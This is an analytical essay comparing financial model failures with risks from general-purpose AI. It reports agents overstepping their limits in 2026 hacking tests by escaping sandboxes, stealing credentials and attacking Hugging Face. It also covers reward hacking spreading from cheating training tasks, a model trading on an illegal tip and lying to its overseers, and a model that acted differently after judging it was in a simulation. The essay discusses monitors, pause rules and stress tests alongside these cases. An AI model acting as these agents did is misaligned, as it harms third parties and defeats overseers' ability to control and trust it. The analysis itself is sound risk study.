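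This was a true common cause, because one supplier's error made tests fail at competing companies. Statements from two developers and the supplier support this, so it is better documented than the quant funds' shared risk software. Like investors who relied on shared ratings, the developers had accepted an outsider's work without checking it closely enough. The scale was very different, though. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced test runs. One break-in also did not make the next more likely, unlike in 2007, when one fund's sales made sales by other funds more likely.

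Irregular's involvement can't explain everything that went wrong that summer. The Irish Times links the firm to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI says the two were separate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from OpenAI and another developer took 19 unauthorised actions in a test of its own, which it had deliberately connected to the internet. In all these cases, the testers had reduced the safeguards and the agents went too far in trying to complete a task, so the way developers train and test models may also be a common cause.

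Sharing a contractor also helped the news spread. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and by the end of the month Google had heard about incidents from May.

### How quickly people could stop the agents

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The British institute, which began its test on 25 July, was faster. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Zillow had to wait months to learn what its houses would sell for, but the agents' actions were logged as they happened, and detection was delayed because people checked so little of the record.

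OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, much as the builders of the New York Fed's new nowcast added a pandemic factor. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June nobody acted on one.

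For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. If Hugging Face's 17,000 events were spread evenly over three days, the agents caused about 120 every half hour.

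The rule will also be hard to keep if false alarms are common. Suppose one test run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitor catches 90% of those runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor's rates are invented.

| In 100,000 test runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, so staff will be tempted to dismiss them all. Irregular points out that hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack.

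Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks for training tasks that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. These overrides also made the system worse, even though the reviewers, unlike the rating agencies' analysts, had no sales target to meet.

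### What stopping cost

OpenAI refers to great cost and delay but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had already taken some precautions in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort largely did not cover tests run by contractors, where the break-ins happened.

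Pausing an agent is in one respect easier than overriding a credit model, because a developer that stops a test doesn't need to replace it that day. A bank that distrusts its loss estimate still has to report a figure in its accounts, so its staff need a better estimate of their own, such as an overlay. A pause also takes effect immediately, whereas Zillow had to keep buying houses it had already agreed to buy. But a pause can't recover stolen credentials, and the longer it lasts, the further the developer falls behind competitors that keep working.

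### What evidence justified a restart

OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after repairing the faults it knew about. In August, it asked for further measures, including stronger isolation, wider monitoring and smaller training runs to check the models' behaviour.

It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets placed outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, which matters a great deal for rare events. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent test, its chance of passing n tests without a fault is:

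(1 − p)ⁿ

An AI model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, for the same reason that a backtest on ordinary days is weak evidence of how a financial model will perform in a crisis.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not indicate misbehaviour this severe. It resumed most training after adding a monitor, and outside tests once its partners had agreed to new rules. The partners must verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems are off limits. At the end of August, some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending human review or a better monitor.

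Anthropic also tested how much its precautions helped. It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause such behaviour, but the comparison overstates the benefit of the April freeze, because without the freeze only some of the tasks would have been faulty.

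### Who wrote the record

Most of these facts come from the companies whose agents caused the harm. Hugging Face's account partly corroborates OpenAI's. Hugging Face described the attack before OpenAI came forward, and the stolen credentials it had replaced matched ones that OpenAI found in its agents' files. Google told the affected companies about the break-ins but made no public statement until journalists reported them. Other incidents may not have been disclosed.

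Developers also have an interest in how people interpret the incidents. In July, Anthropic said its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. A month later it described them as both, and named recklessness and motivated reasoning as faults in the models. Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its account, but the revision is a reason not to rely on first explanations.

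OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the May warning, the 27 June decision to let the test continue, and everything OpenAI did after it found out.

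## Where the comparison with general-purpose AI breaks down

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept their skills in unfamiliar surroundings. They found security flaws, shared what they learned and continued working on their task. A credit model in unfamiliar conditions, by contrast, simply produces worse numbers. Some of the other differences between financial models and general-purpose AI suggest that AI will cope better than financial models did, while others suggest that its failures will be harder to notice or to pay for.

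### Facts that a scorecard has no field for

A lender's scorecard uses a fixed list of facts about each applicant. In the factory town described earlier, ten years with the same employer raises a borrower's score. News that the factory will close doesn't change the score, because the scorecard has no field for it. A language model can take the closure notice as input and work out what might follow.

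Suppose the scorecard gives the factory's workers a 3% chance of default. The language model estimates that 40% of them will still be out of work when their redundancy pay runs out, that 30% of this group will default, and that the rest will default at the old rate. Its estimate is:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 3% = 13.8%

The lender may never have made a loan in a town like this. JPMorgan's mortgage analysts also predicted an event missing from their data by adding up smaller events, but they had to design a method for that one question. A language model can attempt this kind of prediction for almost any question.

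In 2020, a language model with access to the text of the CARES Act could have warned a lender that the new reporting rule would remove information from credit files. Such a model would have helped much less between 2001 and 2004, when mortgage lenders seem to have checked borrowers less carefully without announcing it.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical, warning that AI struggles with unforeseen events because it relies on past data. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. In a policy note based on the report, they accept that generative AI may get better at predicting things outside historical experience, but call such predictions "untested and noisy".

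The factory estimate, for example, rises from 13.8% to 31.2% if 60% of the workers stay unemployed and half of those default, and the lender has no past closures to help it judge which figure is closer. The news may also be false, like the commentary that misled the simulated traders, or the system may misread it, as Mythos 5 misread the date.

Even so, a rough estimate that allows for the closure is usually better than a precise one that ignores it. The lender could still go wrong by treating the 13.8% as if it were as well supported as the 3%.

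### Systems that keep their skills and pursue the wrong aim

A system can also fail in new conditions without becoming less capable. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that earned rewards in training, then skilfully pursues it in a new situation where its developers wanted something else.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the program still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

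"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same rewards on every training level, so more levels of that kind could not have separated them. The two credit formulas that agreed up to four applications had the same problem, but they differed in the default rates they predicted rather than in their aims. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but the researchers could do that only because they knew which two aims the program might confuse.

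Newer evidence from language models is less clear-cut. Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. When the model received a private tip, it traded on it illegally and lied about it to its overseers. The model may have balanced its two stated aims badly rather than learned a wrong aim.

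Anthropic's experiment with 80 training tasks that allowed cheating is closer to CoinRun, because behaviour rewarded in training seems to have spread to settings where nobody had rewarded it. But Anthropic deliberately chose those tasks, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often it does. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the agents may have been pursuing the task they were given by means nobody had approved.

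This kind of failure is difficult to monitor. When customers' habits change, a fraud detector raises more false alarms or misses more fraud, and staff eventually notice. But a misdirected agent may score as well as before. Suppose a bank trains an agent to settle complaints at a time when nearly all customers who stop writing are satisfied. The agent learns to make people stop writing. In a crisis, it still closes 950 of every 1,000 complaints, so the bank records the same 95% success rate as before, but only 600 of those 950 customers have had their problem solved.

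One response is to check whether an agent did only what it was allowed to do, as well as how good the result was. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the US regulator of national banks now suggests that activity outside an AI system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable. Such a rule covers an agent that reaches the internet without permission, but it would not catch the complaints agent, which only answered complaints.

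In finance, people rather than models have mostly been the ones working skilfully towards the wrong target. Subprime lenders became good at making loans that looked safe on paper, and bankers used optimisation programs to find the riskiest pools that would still get a AAA rating. The subprime crisis's lessons about incentives may therefore apply to AI agents better than its lessons about statistical error.

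### Work that nobody can backtest

A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so a lender can compare its forecast with the outcome. Much of the work people give to AI has no such outcome. If a company follows an AI system's advice to choose one supplier over another, the company never learns how the other supplier would have performed.

US bank regulators base their approach to models on outcomes. Their main guidance was SR 11-7 from April 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance still relies on outcomes but does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, even for the models the guidance covers.

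In June, the regulators had not yet issued their promised request for information about banks' use of AI, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to ask banks about AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has published a request for comment that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes its subject as examinations of banks' computer systems, not banks' use of AI.

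The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, fills part of the gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, which covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The document is a guide for bank examiners and creates no new requirements. The OCC suggests scaling controls to the harm an AI system could do rather than to its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

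Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, testing a system at a single point in time may not be enough when its answers vary or its behaviour changes with updates and new prompts. A frozen credit model, by contrast, gives the same applicant the same score every time, so results collected over years all apply to the same model.

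Suppose a bank's staff can check 100 answers from each version of an AI system before the supplier replaces it. The old version got 2% of its answers wrong, so staff usually found about two errors. If the new version gets 4% wrong, staff will still find two or fewer errors about 23% of the time. A larger sample would help, but people have to judge each answer, and they may miss the errors that matter.

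For example, suppose reviewers notice 60% of familiar errors but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, and wrongly reject 5% of sound answers. At first, 10% of the system's answers contain errors, all of familiar kinds. Then conditions change, and another 10% of its answers contain unfamiliar errors.

| Conditions | True error rate | Error rate the reviewers report |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 10.5% |
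| Changed | 20% | 11.0% |

The true error rate has doubled, but the reported rate has hardly changed. By contrast, a lender whose defaults doubled would find out, even if it took two years.

The lack of outcomes matters most for AI advice, plans and judgements, which have no quick test. Some other AI work can be checked much sooner than a loan can. A computer program passes or fails its tests, and an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game either finishes the level or doesn't. Backtests also protected finance less than they seemed to, since an ordinary backtest would not have shown Zillow that sellers were selectively accepting its most generous offers.

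### Danielsson's case against AI in a crisis

Finance also has a much longer record of disasters. Advanced AI has been widely used for only a few years, and the break-ins of 2026 are among its first serious incidents. If a disaster has the same probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Three quiet years would still happen 5% of the time if p were 63%, while a hundred quiet years would be that unlikely if p were only 3%. So a short record without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety, and even this calculation assumes the systems stay the same.

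Danielsson gives reasons to think the long financial record is less useful than it looks. Data from extreme days are scarce, and crises differ in their details, partly because people learn from them. After each crisis, banks and regulators change how the system works, so the next one starts in a part of the system they were not watching.

People also react to attempts to control them. If investors hear that a fund will limit withdrawals next week, many will withdraw their money today. Danielsson suspects that even financial institutions don't know how they would behave under extreme stress. An AI system can't learn these reactions from past data if they depend on circumstances that have never occurred. He concludes that AI has the least knowledge to draw on in the situations where people most need its help.

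Danielsson also worries about speed. When a shock hits, an institution can stay in the market or run, which means selling assets and calling in loans. He expects AI systems to stay during small shocks, which steadies prices, and to run all at once when a shock threatens bankruptcy.

An invented example shows how sudden the change could be. A bank earns €1 million if it stays and the market recovers, loses €95 million if it stays and the market collapses, and loses €4 million if it sells now. If the chance of collapse is p, staying is better when:

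(1 − p) × 1 − p × 95 > −4, which means p < 5.2%

If every bank's AI estimates p at 5%, they all stay, but if news raises every estimate to 6%, they all sell. Human managers with varied estimates and attitudes to risk would sell at different times, so some would still be there to buy.

The experiments with simulated investors only partly support this. Language models stayed in a sound fund, but copies of one model made different choices when the fund's investments were middling. Danielsson treats AI as a system that single-mindedly maximises what it was told to, but the trial-and-error programs that all withdrew from a sound fund did not fit that description either. He also overstates how much people differ, since investors in 2006 had bought very similar mortgage securities, relying on the same ratings.

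### Can a system adapt while others react to it?

One reply to Danielsson is that an AI system doesn't need data from a similar crisis if it can learn during the new one. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by trying actions and observing the results. A fraud-detection system built on such a model could read about the lockdown, contact a few customers and change its criteria the same day. Danielsson says that current AI cannot use intuition and broad education to fill gaps in its instructions, as people can. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this claim directly, but Astra's success without any instructions is some evidence against it.

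But the games have fixed rules, which don't change when a player experiments. In a panic, a bank that sells a small amount of a bond to test the market may lead others to sell theirs, changing the market conditions it was trying to measure.

Adapting can also make an error grow. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model traders whose AI systems learn from prices that their own trades have moved. Suppose the systems wrongly predict that a share will rise, and their users buy it. The price rises, the developers retrain the systems on the new data, and the prediction now looks correct. Meng and Chen calculate how much this feedback multiplies losses in a bad event:

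M = 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, β is the strength of the feedback and λ′ measures how much trades move prices. The estimates are about 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ and 0.28 for β. With r estimated at 0.15 to 0.35, M is between 1.18 and 1.54, so a loss of €100 million would become €118 million to €154 million.

The figures are quite uncertain. Meng and Chen infer the spread of AI from the growing similarity of investors' holdings, which could have other causes. They accept that establishing how strong the feedback is would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions. They also find that returns differed among AI-using institutions about as much in stressed markets as in calm ones, while returns among other institutions differed more in stressed markets. This fits their theory that AI users share errors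 all the time, but the data are quarterly and include few crises.

In their model, people's own judgement also gets worse as they rely on AI, so they are less able to take over when the systems fail. Reading new information and asking questions may help an AI system in a crisis, but retraining on data that the system has influenced may do harm, so these two kinds of adaptation need separate tests.

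### Stress tests for AI systems

Testers can put copies of the same AI system through an invented emergency a thousand times, which they have never been able to do with bankers. Nobody can rerun the autumn of 2008 to see what the banks would have done if Lehman Brothers had survived.

In a bank stress test, a supervisor describes a severe scenario, such as a deep recession, and banks calculate whether they would have enough capital to survive it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has recommended regular stress tests of AI systems, along with contingency plans and human oversight in crises, according to Business Today. The article doesn't describe how the tests would work. A supervisor might give a bank's lending system a month of invented loan applications set during a lockdown, record its decisions and stated confidence, and check whether it referred doubtful cases to a person. A second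 test could switch the system off and measure how long staff could manage without it.

Danielsson similarly wants authorities to have AI systems that connect directly to those of private institutions, to try out rules and detect stress earlier. He is wary of letting AI invent stress scenarios, because it may produce nonsense where it has little data.

Testing each bank separately could miss the most important effect. Suppose each bank's system sells €1 billion of bonds for every 1% fall in their price, and each €1 billion sold lowers the price by another 0.08%. The total fall after an initial 1% shock is:

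- with one bank: 1%/(1 − 0.08) = 1.09%
- with ten banks: 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%

Every bank could pass its own stress test even though together they would turn a small shock into a large one. A useful test would have to let the banks' systems react to one another.

A test would also have to convince the systems that the emergency was real, or at least show that their belief about this didn't affect their behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation after deciding that it was in a simulation. A system could also do the opposite and behave more cautiously in a test than it would in practice.

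### Who pays when the system is wrong

A financial system can survive bad models because other arrangements absorb their errors. The first is capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank with €100 million of loans might fund them with €92 million from depositors and €8 million of capital. If its model predicts losses of 1% and actual losses are 5%, the shareholders lose €5 million and the depositors lose nothing. If losses reach 10%, the capital runs out and the bank is €2 million short of what it owes depositors.

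Circuit breakers halt trading on an exchange after a sharp price movement, which gives buyers time to appear and investors time to check the news. But a halt triggered by a fall in the whole market would not have helped the quant funds on the first two days of their losses, because the S&P 500 was rising. Central banks provide a third form of protection by lending to institutions that own sound assets but have run out of cash, so that they don't have to sell everything at once.

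Cecchetti and colleagues consider adjusting capital and liquidity requirements for AI the most urgent change, since AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and bank runs faster. They also suggest that authorities may need circuit breakers in more markets, and may even use AI to manage central bank lending when events move too fast for people. Danielsson wants this lending to start automatically, because a bank's AI might act before its chief executive can answer a call from the central bank. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

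Cecchetti and colleagues think that recalibrating existing tools is probably enough, although they allow that dependence on a few AI suppliers may require more fundamental reform. Danielsson doubts that conventional tools will work in markets run by AI. They also disagree about the main problem. AI's dependence on past data is central to Danielsson's argument, but the ESRB report by Cecchetti and colleagues puts it only ninth when ranking eleven features of AI by how much they could add to systemic risk. The report puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first.

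If a bank's AI system approves too many bad loans, the bank's capital absorbs the loss, as it would with any other model. There is less protection against losses when AI systems fail outside finance.

| Protection in finance | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Insurance, or a requirement that AI suppliers share losses | Gaps in cover and unclear legal responsibility |
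| Trading halts | Kill switches and pauses | Each company decides for itself when to stop |
| Central bank lending | Backup systems and staff who can take over | Backups may share the fault, and money can't undo every harm |

Insurance for generative AI is developing more slowly than the lawsuits over it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that lawsuits related to generative AI in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies still left large gaps in coverage.

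Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that AI suppliers should have "skin in the game", as hedge fund managers do when they invest their own money. This would discourage carelessness, but it can't prevent honest mistakes. Bear Stearns executives had their own money in the mortgage funds that collapsed.

Regulators are paying more attention to kill switches. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US examiners have been asking banks how they would shut down autonomous systems, and that European supervisors are pressing for better recovery plans. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches among the controls in the new US framework. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists procedures for reversing harmful actions.

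A kill switch differs from a trading halt, which an exchange applies to everyone at once under rules it has published in advance. A bank that switches off its own agent does nothing about the same model at other banks, and neither did the pauses by individual AI developers in 2026. Nagaraj and Lee's point about spares also applies, because a backup built on the same model isn't an independent replacement. AI has no real equivalent of a central bank either. A central bank can create money for a bank that needs it, but nobody can make medical records secret again after an agent has published them.

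### Which way each difference points

The financial record probably overstates the risk where AI systems can use current information and testers can check the results quickly. It understates the risk where a system may skilfully pursue the wrong aim, where nobody learns the right answer, or where no reserve exists to cover the harm. For two of the differences between financial models and general-purpose AI, it is unknown whether the record overstates or understates the risk.

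| Difference | Finance as a guide to AI | Evidence that would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI can use news and documents | Too gloomy | Frequent confident errors about events that were widely reported |
| Testers can repeat an emergency with copies of a system | Too gloomy | Systems that behave differently in tests and in real use |
| Skills can survive when the intended aim does not | Too reassuring | Tests that reliably reveal a wrong aim before release |
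| Much AI work has no known outcome | Too reassuring | Reviewers who catch unfamiliar errors as often as familiar ones |
| AI has few buffers outside finance | Too reassuring | Insurance that pays, and shutdowns that work across companies |
| Advanced AI has a short record | Unknown | More years of use, with full disclosure of incidents |
| AI can adapt during a crisis | Unknown | Joint stress tests in which many systems react to one another |

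The balance between benefit and risk depends on the job. An AI system that helps a lender interpret a factory closure gains a lot from reading the news, and the lender's capital covers losses from the system's mistakes. An agent with access to a hospital's computers may cause harm that no financial reserve can repair, even if it understands the situation perfectly.
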